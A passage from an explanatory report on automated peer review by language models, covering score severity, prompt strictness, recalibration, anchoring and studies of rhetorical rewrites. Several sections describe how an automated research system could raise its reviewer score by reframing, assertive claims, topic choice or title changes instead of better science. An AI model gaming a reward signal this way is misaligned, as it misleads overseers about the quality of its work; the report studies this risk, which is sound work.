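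Yamada and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer beat the human committee on F1, which combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer identifies with the share of its acceptances that are correct. F1 tends to be higher when more of the papers in a sample were accepted, and accepted papers made up 35% and 44% of the two ICLR samples but only 27% of the NeurIPS sample. If the ICLR samples had the NeurIPS proportion and the automated reviewer's error rates stayed the same, its F1 would fall from 0.62 and 0.67 to about 0.54 and 0.51. The human committee's F1 was 0.49, so most of the automated reviewer's apparent lead comes from the higher share of accepted papers in the ICLR samples.

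The test had another flaw, which Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. It compared the final versions of accepted ICLR papers with the original submissions of rejected ones. The accepted papers already included corrections made in response to their reviews, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart.

### Differences between models and research fields

How closely an automated reviewer matches human reviewers' strictness depends heavily on the model. When Yamada and colleagues gave different models the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Stricter or more lenient instructions also change these rates.

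More recent models differ less, but one company's scores still can't stand in for another's. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to three models with identical instructions. A third of the papers had been accepted as oral presentations, a third as posters, and a third had been rejected. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, so that a model couldn't separate them merely by favouring popular subjects, and removed any sign of the decision from the files. The median ratings were:

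| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones. Gemini's scores were about two points higher, so it gave the typical rejected paper a 6, which is on the accept side of ICLR's scale. A developer who switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini without changing the threshold would suddenly see more papers pass.

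None of the models' ratings distinguished orals from posters, though the average human ratings did. The comparison favours the human ratings, because each model gave one rating on a coarse scale, while the human figures averaged several ratings that had also informed the decisions. The NeurIPS committees also barely agreed on which papers deserved special attention. Even so, a score that stops rising once a paper is good enough for a poster is a poor way to pick the best of several good papers.

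*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* compared more models, 12 in all, with human reviewers on 898 papers from three conferences, and found that the gap between model and human scores varied by model and conference. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers higher than human reviewers did, by an average of 1.5 points at ICLR 2023, 1.8 at ICLR 2025 and 2.4 at NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower on average at both ICLR meetings. A fixed correction would therefore have to be specific to one model and one conference, and even then it might fail, because the gaps also varied between research tracks. At ICLR 2025, models often overrated papers on machine learning systems, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI (which combines neural networks with symbolic logic) by more than papers on neuroscience or reinforcement learning. An automated research system that chose its own topics could raise its average score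 by switching to a field where models overrate papers more.

The models also overrated weak papers more than strong ones. Some of this would happen even with an unbiased reviewer, because papers with very low human averages got them partly by drawing unusually harsh reviewers. A new rating of those papers, human or automated, should be higher on average. The pattern also means that the average gap between model and human scores depends on the share of weak papers in the sample. Only about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 sample had been rejected, far less than among ordinary submissions, so the same models' scores would probably be higher relative to human ratings on a normal batch.

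### Telling strong papers from weak ones by counting comments

Some review systems return comments but no score. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested whether such systems write more comments on worse papers. They paired strong and weak papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and counted how often the weak one drew more comments. The best combination, the open-source system OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, got 83% of pairs right. A single prompt to a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 80%.

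These figures depend on how different the paired papers were. When Nguyen and colleagues paired the papers with the highest and lowest human ratings, the best combination ordered 94% of pairs correctly. When they paired randomly chosen highlighted and rejected papers, it ordered 66% correctly, with a confidence interval of 40% to 89%, so it may have done no better than chance. Choosing more dissimilar papers can by itself produce a difference this large. Under a normal model, a score that correlates at 0.54 with the human average orders about 68% of random pairs correctly, but about 94% of pairs that match a paper from the top tenth by human rating with one from the bottom tenth.

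Nguyen and colleagues used only papers from 2021 and 2022 so that citations had time to build up, but the models' training data may have included the best-known of these papers and praise for them.

### Better reviews than well-paid experts

The strongest evidence for automated review concerns written reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used reviews from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give faculty members detailed comments on their drafts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 manuscripts and compared its reviews with 134 human ones. The model worked from the human reviewers' instructions in one version and had a custom prompt and web search in another.

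The main judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review counted as the winner only if it won both times. The AI reviews won between 87% and 100% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of the review. A judge that sees only the two reviews rewards confident mistakes, so King and Worthington also gave it the manuscript. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of 134 pairs. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews and no invented sources.

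An AI judge might simply prefer AI prose. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, though these covered only 10 pairs.

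Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other objections: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model had generated the dimensions for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The last objection matters most, because an editor from another field may not notice that a plausible criticism is wrong. But it doesn't easily explain such one-sided results, especially against reviewers who were well paid and carefully chosen. Earlier comparisons at medical journals had mixed results, and they mostly tested weaker models or ordinary unpaid reviews.

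In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

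The format somewhat favoured the AI reviewers, which could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. A short list of a reviewer's best points will usually have a higher success rate than a long list. All 82 papers were published, so the study couldn't test whether AI reviewers recognise a paper that should not be published. Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share, including poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across several files, and overstating minor problems.

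### Why a good review can come with a poor score

Neither study shows that the AI reviewers would have scored the papers accurately. The Harvard service asks its reviewers to help authors and tells them not to focus on whether a draft suits a particular journal. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists rated criticisms rather than papers. Turning a list of criticisms into a score requires deciding how much each one matters, and a reviewer who finds real problems can still misjudge whether they justify rejecting the paper.

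Human and automated reviewers seem to emphasise different problems. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the models' reviews more often criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviews more often raised computing costs. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, nearly every model devoted less of its criticism to clarity than humans did. For GPT-5.4, the difference was 15 percentage points.

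Conversely, an automated reviewer can give a reasonable score but weaker criticism. Kim and colleagues report that 59.8% of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's criticisms and 57.6% of OpenAIReview's were correct, significant and well supported. Their own tool reached 95.5%, but an outside group should repeat the comparison. *Beyond Rating* (2026) argues more generally that matching human scores doesn't capture what makes a review constructive.

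Teo and colleagues propose judging automated reviewers by the errors they catch. They planted contradictions in conference papers, and their own system, built on Claude models, found more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, it raised the same or a similar problem in only 26% of cases, compared with 14% for the 2024 AI Scientist reviewer. Many of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, for which neither system was designed, but the low rates show how often an automated reviewer can miss a serious error and so fail to lower the paper's score for it.

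### What agreement with a human average justifies

Developers often compare automated scores with the average of a paper's human ratings. This gives a higher correlation than comparing them with a single human's ratings, even though the automated reviewer is no better. With ratings like those in Jiang and Ng's sample, a score that correlates at 0.42 with one human would correlate at about 0.54 with the average of three. Comparing that 0.54 with the 0.41 correlation between two individual humans would make an ordinary automated reviewer look exceptional. The fair comparison is with an additional human, whose rating would correlate with the same average at about 0.53.

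A result at this level justifies using the score as one more opinion when sorting a mixed batch of papers. If the automated reviewer's errors are independent of the humans', adding its score to three human ratings helps as much as adding a fourth human reviewer. In the same simple model, the correlation between the panel's average and human reviewers' shared judgment rises from 0.82 to 0.86.

Five automated reviews would not help five times as much as one, because their errors are not independent. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 ICLR papers and found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews, with average similarities of 0.88 and 0.81 respectively. Averaging five scores from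 one model leaves its bias in place, and their close agreement can be mistaken for certainty.

A correlation between automated and human scores also can't justify a fixed pass mark. That requires a separate check that the two sets of scores are at similar levels, using the same model, conference and, ideally, research field. A correlation across different papers may not hold across drafts of a single paper. The papers in these studies were written mainly for human reviewers, so the correlations don't show how far a developer can trust the score of a paper that a system has revised to raise its automated score.

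## What conservative scoring instructions change

If an automated reviewer scores papers too generously, adding a few sentences to its prompt asking for stricter scoring can bring its average score close to the human average. This doesn't necessarily make it better at telling good papers from bad ones, or harder to game.

A prompt can make an automated reviewer conservative in several ways. It can give the model the role of a selective area chair, tell it to choose the lower score when undecided, or set conditions that a paper must meet to earn a high rating. It can also quote historical average ratings, tell the model to subtract a point from its first impression, or ask for a critical tone. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) tested all of these in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*.

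### Ten prompts on the same 7,083 papers

Qin and colleagues collected 7,083 public submissions to ICLR 2024, each with three to five human reviews, and had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 score every paper under ten prompts. Five of the prompts form a series:

- The baseline contained the paper, the review form and a rubric.
- The second prompt added reviewer guidelines.
- The third added rules on conduct and ethics.
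- The area-chair prompt added selectivity. A 6 required clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, a 7 required comprehensive evidence, and the model had to choose the lower score when undecided between two.
- The last prompt put the typical conference average at 5.0 to 5.5. It told the model to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two for noticeable weaknesses.

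The other five prompts varied the tone and depth of the review. The critical prompt instructed the model to be sceptical about assumptions and missing evidence, but not to lower scores mechanically.

| Prompt | Mean difference from humans | Mean absolute error | Standard deviation of differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.460 | 1.577 | 1.157 | 0.377 |
| Plus reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.526 | 1.160 | 0.392 |
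| Plus conduct and ethics | 1.399 | 1.528 | 1.148 | 0.399 |
| Area chair | 0.199 | 0.942 | 1.153 | 0.387 |
| Historical average and subtraction | 0.052 | 0.961 | 1.183 | 0.321 |
| Standard tone | 1.330 | 1.464 | 1.127 | 0.423 |
| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.449 | 1.148 | 0.389 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 1.134 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.359 | 1.490 | 1.136 | 0.407 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.115 | 1.146 | 0.403 |

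The area-chair prompt removed most of the excess over human ratings and cut the mean absolute error from 1.577 to 0.942. Rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. It had already reached 0.399 with the third prompt and fell slightly when Qin and colleagues added the selectivity instructions, so those instructions don't explain the gain.

The area-chair prompt reduced the error almost entirely by lowering the average score. The paper-to-paper standard deviation of the gap between automated and human scores barely changed. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.157, moving their average from 1.460 to 0.199 should by itself cut the mean absolute error from 1.57 to 0.94, which almost exactly matches the observed drop. Subtracting 1.26 points from every baseline score would have reduced the error about as much.

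The rule about choosing the lower of two adjacent scores can't explain the whole drop, because it lowers a paper's score by at most one point and the average fell by 1.2 points between the third prompt and the area-chair prompt. The conditions for earning a 6 or a 7 probably caused much of the drop.

The prompt with historical averages and subtraction nearly matched the human average score, but its ranking of the papers agreed least with the human ranking. Subtracting the same amount from every paper would not have changed their order, so the model must have lowered some scores more than others. The quoted average may have drawn scores towards the middle of the scale, where more papers tie. The model may also have counted weaknesses twice, once in the preliminary rating and again in the deduction. Its soundness scores were higher than under the area-chair prompt, so the lower overall ratings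 did not come from a harsher view of the papers' methods.

The critical tone lowered ratings by about 0.6 points compared with the standard tone, despite the instruction not to lower them mechanically. It also weakened the rank correlation between automated and human soundness scores from 0.348 to 0.229, the lowest of the ten prompts.

Qin and colleagues tested the ten prompts on only one model and one year of one conference. The two strictest prompts each changed several instructions at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them. DeepSeek's training data may also have included the papers and their public reviews. The prompts allowed every whole number from 1 to 10, while ICLR's reviewers that year could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, which may explain some of the difference in level between the model's scores and the reviewers' scores.

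### Severity and discrimination

Specialists in educational testing distinguish a rater's severity, which is how low the rater scores work of a given quality, from the rater's discrimination, which is how well the scores separate better work from worse. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to language models that rate summaries, gives severity an exact meaning:

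log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A stricter rater has a higher ρ, which lowers the odds of the higher score for every text. But if a revision raises θ by 1, those odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 for strict and lenient raters alike, because ρ is the same before and after the revision. More general versions, such as the one in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), also include a discrimination parameter for each rater, which is high when the rater gives similar scores to work of similar quality.

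Both models estimate quality from the ratings, so if every rater likes confident prose, a more confident draft will appear to have a higher θ.

How strictly a model scores can be almost unrelated to how well its scores correlate with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below them. Yet the correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models, including 0.53 for the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.50 for the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B.

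Severity alone can also make reviewers appear to disagree about which papers are good. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested automated reviewers with different personas and found that the critical and permissive personas had near-zero or negative agreement with the others after correction for chance. A reviewer that rejects almost everything will have near-zero chance-corrected agreement with the others even if it ranks the papers exactly as they do.

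Written objections have a similar problem, because changing how readily an AI reviewer objects doesn't make it better at identifying which objections matter. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) compared the flaws that AI reviewers called decisive with those that area chairs treated as decisive. In rejected papers, only 36% of the best system's decisive flaws matched the area chairs'. Another system rarely called a flaw decisive, so it raised few false alarms on accepted papers, but only 18% of its decisive flaws in rejected papers matched.

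### Correcting scores with a straight line

A developer can also correct the scores afterwards, without changing the prompt. Qin and colleagues used a linear recalibration, which gives the automated scores the same average and standard deviation as the human ones:

A′ = aA + b, where a = σ(H) / σ(A) and b = μ(H) − aμ(A)

A is the automated score, H is the human score, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose four papers receive these scores:

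| Paper | Human score | Automated score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The human scores are spread twice as widely as the automated ones, so a = 2 and b = 5 − 2 × 7.5 = −10. Recalibration removes the average excess of 2.5 points and cuts the mean absolute error from 2.5 to 2, but it makes the score for paper 3 worse, since the automated reviewer had matched the human score exactly. The order does not change, so the rank correlation stays at 0.6. Paper 2 still ranks above paper 1 and paper 4 still ranks above paper 3, both contrary to the human scores.

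Suppose a revision raises paper 2's automated score from 7 to 8. Its recalibrated score rises from 4 to 6, a gain of 2 points instead of 1. The constant b cancels when one version's score is subtracted from another's, so recalibration multiplies every score change by a, whether the change comes from better experiments, flattery or noise between repeat runs. A developer who compares gains before and after recalibration could mistake a change of units for faster progress.

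### Errors that one correction leaves behind

Qin and colleagues recalibrated the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way, which made each model's average across all the papers match the human average. But all four models still underrated papers on learning theory, by 0.36 to 0.62 points, and overrated papers on the societal and ethical side of AI. For generative models and reinforcement learning, the average gap was at most 0.11 points. Human reviewers also agreed less with each other about the ethics papers than about those on generative models or reinforcement learning, so noisier human ratings may explain part of the models' weaker rank agreement on the ethics papers.

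Title length had a surprisingly large association with how far the models' scores exceeded human ratings. Qin and colleagues compared the third of papers with the longest titles with the third with the shortest, adjusting for research area, author characteristics and a prediction of the human rating based on the full text. The excess was 0.74 to 0.91 points larger for papers with long titles. It was 0.10 to 0.29 points smaller for papers with many formulas. These are associations among real submissions, so they don't show that lengthening a title would raise a paper's score. Long titles may be more common in particular kinds of work, or human reviewers may give papers with long titles lower ratings. But a title is easy to change, and a system that revises papers to raise their scores could soon find out whether its length matters.

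Such leftover errors can lead to wrong pass/fail decisions. In Sunkavalli's essay study, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Correcting its average score with 100 human-scored essays cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. A recalibration that also matched the spread of the scores did no better at the pass mark.

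Severity can also depend on the quality of the work. On two of four sets of English school essays, the models were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, and on another set they did the opposite. A correction can go out of date when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the Brazilian scores by an average of 133 points.

### Putting a score in the prompt

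Giving the reviewer a starting score is a more direct way to influence how high or low it scores papers. Preiss and Yang (2026) tested such anchors in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, using 98 health research papers that specialists at a British university had rated from 1 to 4. In the prompt, they attributed the starting score to a specialised model and asked the reviewer to depart from it only on substantial evidence.

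The reviewers followed the supplied score only partly. In the main setting, which used the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores for every paper. The model's final score matched the supplied one 31.9% of the time, not far above the 25% expected if it ignored the supplied score. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, so the supplied score had some influence.

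When the models were given the human score, accuracy improved in all seven combinations of model and prompt that Preiss and Yang selected for the comparison. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from 64% to 84%. The smaller model was much less reliable. In its main setting, supplying the human score fixed 69 of 150 wrong scores but also turned 51 of 144 correct scores into wrong ones.

The models had more trouble justifying a lowered score in the written review than a raised one. Their reviews covered more than three-quarters of the strengths that human reviewers had mentioned in papers the models had underrated, but less than a quarter of the weaknesses in papers they had overrated, even when the anchor had brought the score down. A stricter score can therefore come with a review that barely explains it and gives the author little help in improving the paper. The exact shares are uncertain because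 the models were old by 2026 standards and another language model judged the coverage.

Some revision loops also introduce an anchor by accident, by leaving the previous draft's score in the reviewer's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave a random failing score as its previous result. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the information did not reduce the shift in the only numerical test of the warning. This bias could make a real improvement look like a failure, so developers should leave old scores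 out of the reviewer's prompt.

### Why strictness leaves the incentive in place

The system in the earlier example can gain 0.2 points from a day of experiments or 0.5 points from a day of reframing. If a stricter prompt lowers every score by 1.2 points, experiments still add 0.2 and reframing 0.5. Recalibration with a = 2 doubles these gains to 0.4 and 1.0. In both cases the system gets more points per day from reframing, which does not improve the paper's quality.

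Many reinforcement-learning methods also cancel a constant deduction, because they compare each reward with the average reward in a batch. Some then divide by the batch's standard deviation, which cancels the constant factor *a*.

A stricter scoring prompt can increase the pressure to game the reviewer. Suppose the near-duplicates paper scores 6.4 and the system stops revising once a draft passes 6. Under the stricter prompt, the same draft scores 5.2, so the system needs another 0.8 points. Gaining them would take four days of experiments or less than two days of reframing the paper.

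The conclusion would change if the instructions altered what earns points as well as how many points a paper gets. A reviewer that could recognise strong evaluation and required it for a 6 would make the experiments more valuable. The ten-prompt study can't show whether this happened, because DeepSeek read only one version of each paper. The available evidence on rewritten papers is discouraging. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a strict protocol lowered ratings by 1.36 points but didn't consistently change how the ratings responded to rewriting.

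### When a conservative reviewer helps

Conservative instructions are most useful when a decision depends on a fixed threshold and the reviewer is known to be too lenient. If an organisation passes every paper with a score of 6 or more to human experts, correcting scores that are 1.3 points too high will save the experts a lot of reading. Raising the threshold to 7.3 would have much the same effect if the scores were fine-grained enough, without the risk that new instructions change the papers' ranking.

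Strictness also helps when wrong acceptances do enough harm. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 52% of bad papers and rejects 17% of good ones, while a strict reviewer accepts 17% of the bad and rejects 52% of the good. Yamada and colleagues reported the first pair of error rates for their automated reviewer on 2025 papers and the second for the human committee. If 30 of 100 papers are good, the lenient reviewer accepts about 36 bad papers and rejects 5 good ones, while the strict reviewer accepts 12 and rejects 16. The strict reviewer is then better if a wrong acceptance does at least 43% as much harm as a wrong rejection. If 70 of the 100 papers are good, a wrong acceptance has to do at least 2.3 times as much harm.

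Before adding strict instructions, a developer should check that the reviewer needs them. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, GPT-5.4-mini already scored papers below the human average at all three conferences. Lu and colleagues report that the original AI Scientist reviewer, running on GPT-4o, accepted 31% of the papers that ICLR 2022 had rejected and rejected 39% of those the conference had accepted. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), outside researchers report that the system's reviewer rejected all seven papers the system generated for them. They also found its reviews of human-written papers too harsh. Instructions that correct a lenient reviewer would make reviewers like these worse.

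Even a small adjustment can change many decisions, because many papers score close to the acceptance threshold. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) measured how AI reviewers' ratings changed when a paper included a statement that an AI agent had been used. One reviewer's ratings fell by only 0.11 points on average, but its rejection rate for papers it had previously accepted was 13 percentage points higher than when it reviewed them again without the statement.

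## Why reviewers disagree about whether a revision helped

Two automated reviewers can rank a conference's papers in nearly the same order and still disagree about whether a revision improved any one of them. A revision usually changes a paper only slightly, so noise and each reviewer's quirks account for a much larger share of the change in score than of the score itself.

Suppose two reviewers score many papers before and after a revision. The quality that both reviewers detect has a variance of 1 across papers, and each reading adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Each revision has a shared effect on both reviewers' scores, with a variance of 0.01, and a separate effect specific to each reviewer, with a variance of 0.04. A score change includes the noise from two readings, so its noise variance is 0.5.

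| Component | Variance in a score | Variance in a score change |
|---|---|---|
| Paper quality (shared) | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the revision (shared) | none yet | 0.01 |
| Effect of the revision (one reviewer only) | none yet | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.25 | 0.55 |

The correlation between the reviewers is the shared variance divided by the total variance. It is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 for scores of the original papers and 0.01 / 0.55, or about 0.02, for score changes. Averaging ten readings of each version reduces the noise variance in a change to 0.05 and raises the correlation between changes to 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1. Even unlimited readings would raise it only to 0.2, because averaging doesn't remove the reviewer-specific effects.

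If score changes are normally distributed around zero, these reviewers agree on whether a revision raised or lowered the score in 51% of cases with single readings, 53% with ten and 56% with unlimited readings. They would agree more often if most revisions raised both scores, but that agreement wouldn't show which revisions were good. For example, two reviewers in *AppliedScientist* (2026) gave the same revisions average gains of 1.16 and 0.65 points, but these averages don't show that both reviewers raised the same papers' scores.

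A correlation of 0.8 is also higher than many pairs of reviewers reach. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the rank correlation between different models' ratings of the same papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

Real reviewers show a similar gap between agreement on scores and agreement on score changes. *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, an October 2026 study from the University of Auckland by Zongrui Yang and colleagues, compared the scores that generative reviewers gave to original papers and to revisions of whole papers. According to a summary in Yang and Wang's *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), the original scores correlated at 0.804, but the gains correlated at only 0.085 to 0.415.

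### Two acceptance predictors and 3,321 paragraph edits

In their own study, Yang and Wang tested much smaller edits. They used two open models from PaperScorer, a family of models trained to predict acceptance. Both have 3 billion parameters and started from the same language model, but one was trained on ICLR papers and the other on arXiv papers linked to several machine learning venues. Yang and Wang also trained a classifier that needs far less compute and uses word frequencies and counts of features such as figures, equations and citations.

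Yang and Wang asked a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to rewrite single paragraphs of each paper to be more convincing to reviewers, without changing the facts or the strength of the claims. It made up to 24 of these edits per paper. A program then checked that numbers, equations and citations were intact, and another model checked the meaning. The main analysis covered 3,321 edits to 198 ICLR 2026 papers. For each paper, Yang and Wang ranked the edits by how much each one changed a scorer's score, correlated the rankings from different scorers, and averaged the correlations across papers.

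| Scorers compared | Rank correlation on original papers | Average rank correlation on edits |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and ICLR predictor | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Classifier and arXiv predictor | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| ICLR predictor and arXiv predictor | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The two predictors' agreement on edits was just detectable, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.090. The classifier showed no detectable agreement with either predictor. Using one scorer to pick the best of five edits raised another scorer's score no more than picking at random. When the same predictor was used to pick and score the edit, the score rose by 1.8 points out of 100 (ICLR) or 1.3 points (arXiv) more than with a random pick.

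Noise explains only a little of this disagreement. The edits moved the predictors' scores by 1.0 to 1.4 points on average. Rounding error in the 16-bit number format that Yang and Wang had planned to use obscured these changes, so they repeated the scoring in 32-bit precision, which gave the edit correlations in the table. Even in 32-bit precision, adding a single space to a paper moved its score about half as much as an ordinary rewrite did, but the rankings of edits before and after adding a space still correlated at about 0.75. Correcting for this instability would raise the correlation between predictors only from 0.05 to about 0.06.

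A more likely explanation is that training on acceptance decisions hardly determines how a model responds to wording, because the decisions don't show which version of a paragraph is better. When Yang and Wang trained copies of their classifier on separate halves of its data, the copies agreed only weakly about edits. Rewriting a paragraph also doesn't change the number of figures, tables and equations, so these counts, which help rank papers, can't help rank edits.

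The two predictors did agree somewhat when the same method was applied to cruder changes. Yang and Wang made ten versions of each of 50 papers, scrambling the words of a different paragraph in each. The predictors' rankings of these versions correlated at 0.23, though the classifier still agreed with neither.

Yang and Wang also tried DeepReviewer-14B, a model from another family that writes reviews. It showed no agreement on edits with any of the other three scorers. But it also failed the scrambling test, and they ran a compressed version and forced it to give a single rating. The Auckland correlations are therefore better evidence about generative reviewers. The study also leaves open what happens with larger edits, because the confidence intervals for the edits that moved a predictor's score most allowed a correlation with the classifier of up to about 0.17.

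### The rhetoric study

Li and colleagues studied changes to whole papers, using reviewers that write full reviews. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them. Each basic rewrite changed one feature of the presentation in one of two directions, such as making the novelty claims more assertive or more cautious.

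The rewriters had instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning, but they could reword everything else, including captions and tables. Software checked structural elements such as citations, labels and code, but did not check every sentence's meaning, so some rewrites may have changed what a paper claimed.

Each rewriter produced 12 versions of each paper, one for each combination of six features and two directions, for a total of 2,880 rewrites. Another 1,200 that combined the changes in more elaborate ways brought the total to 4,080. Five models reviewed the papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each used a standard protocol and a strict one. Under the strict protocol, reviewers needed concrete evidence to give high ratings and were instructed not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

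These are the average changes in overall rating, compared with the original paper:

| Feature and its two directions | More assertive or elaborate | More cautious or plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broad or narrow framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
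| Contributions: highlighted or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: sophisticated or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Evidence framing and novelty stance affected ratings most. Switching between the two ways of framing evidence changed the chance of a rating of 6 or higher by 13 percentage points on average. In individual combinations of rewriter, reviewer and protocol, emphasising the evidence raised ratings by up to 0.93 points, and cautious novelty claims lowered them by up to 0.73. For novelty and scope, caution lowered ratings more than assertiveness raised them, so a revision that correctly narrows an overbroad claim could lower a paper's score.

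The presentation caused these changes, but the criterion ratings don't show this. In most configurations, changes in the overall rating correlated more strongly with changes in contribution or soundness than with changes in presentation. For Qwen 3.5 Flash under the standard protocol, the correlation was about 0.74 with contribution and 0.29 with presentation. A developer who read only the ratings might conclude that the science had improved.

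### Reviewers that moved in opposite directions

The reviewers in the rhetoric study mostly scored assertive or elaborate rewrites above cautious or plain ones, but they disagreed about whether a rewrite was better than the original. Under the standard protocol, Qwen's average rating rose by about 0.32 points for the more assertive or elaborate versions and fell by about 0.10 for the more cautious or plain ones. Claude Sonnet 5's average rating fell by about 0.12 points for the first kind and 0.32 for the second. A system choosing between the two kinds would usually pick the assertive one with either reviewer, but a system that kept a rewrite only when it outscored the original would tend to keep the assertive version under Qwen and discard it under Sonnet.

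These differences remained in the joint rewrites, where the rewriter applied all six of the more assertive or elaborate changes at once. Under the standard protocol, Opus 4.8's joint rewrites raised ratings by an average of 0.29 points, with gains from all five reviewers. GPT-5.5's raised them by only 0.02, because gains from some reviewers offset losses from others. GPT-5 mini's average rating rose by 0.12 points and Sonnet's fell by 0.14. The contrast was similar under the strict protocol, where ratings rose by an average of 0.46 points for Opus 4.8's rewrites and 0.05 for GPT-5.5's.

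A second round of joint rewriting raised Opus 4.8's average gain to 0.41 points under the standard protocol and 0.62 under the strict one, and a third round added little. When Li and colleagues gave the rewriter a review of its first attempt before the second round, the average gain was slightly smaller than without the review in all four combinations of rewriter and protocol.

This experiment is a weak test of whether a reviewer's comments help raise its own score, because the model that did the rewriting also wrote the review. Only GPT-5.5 both gave feedback and scored the result. Under the standard protocol, it rated the rewrites it had made using its own feedback 0.07 points below the originals on average.

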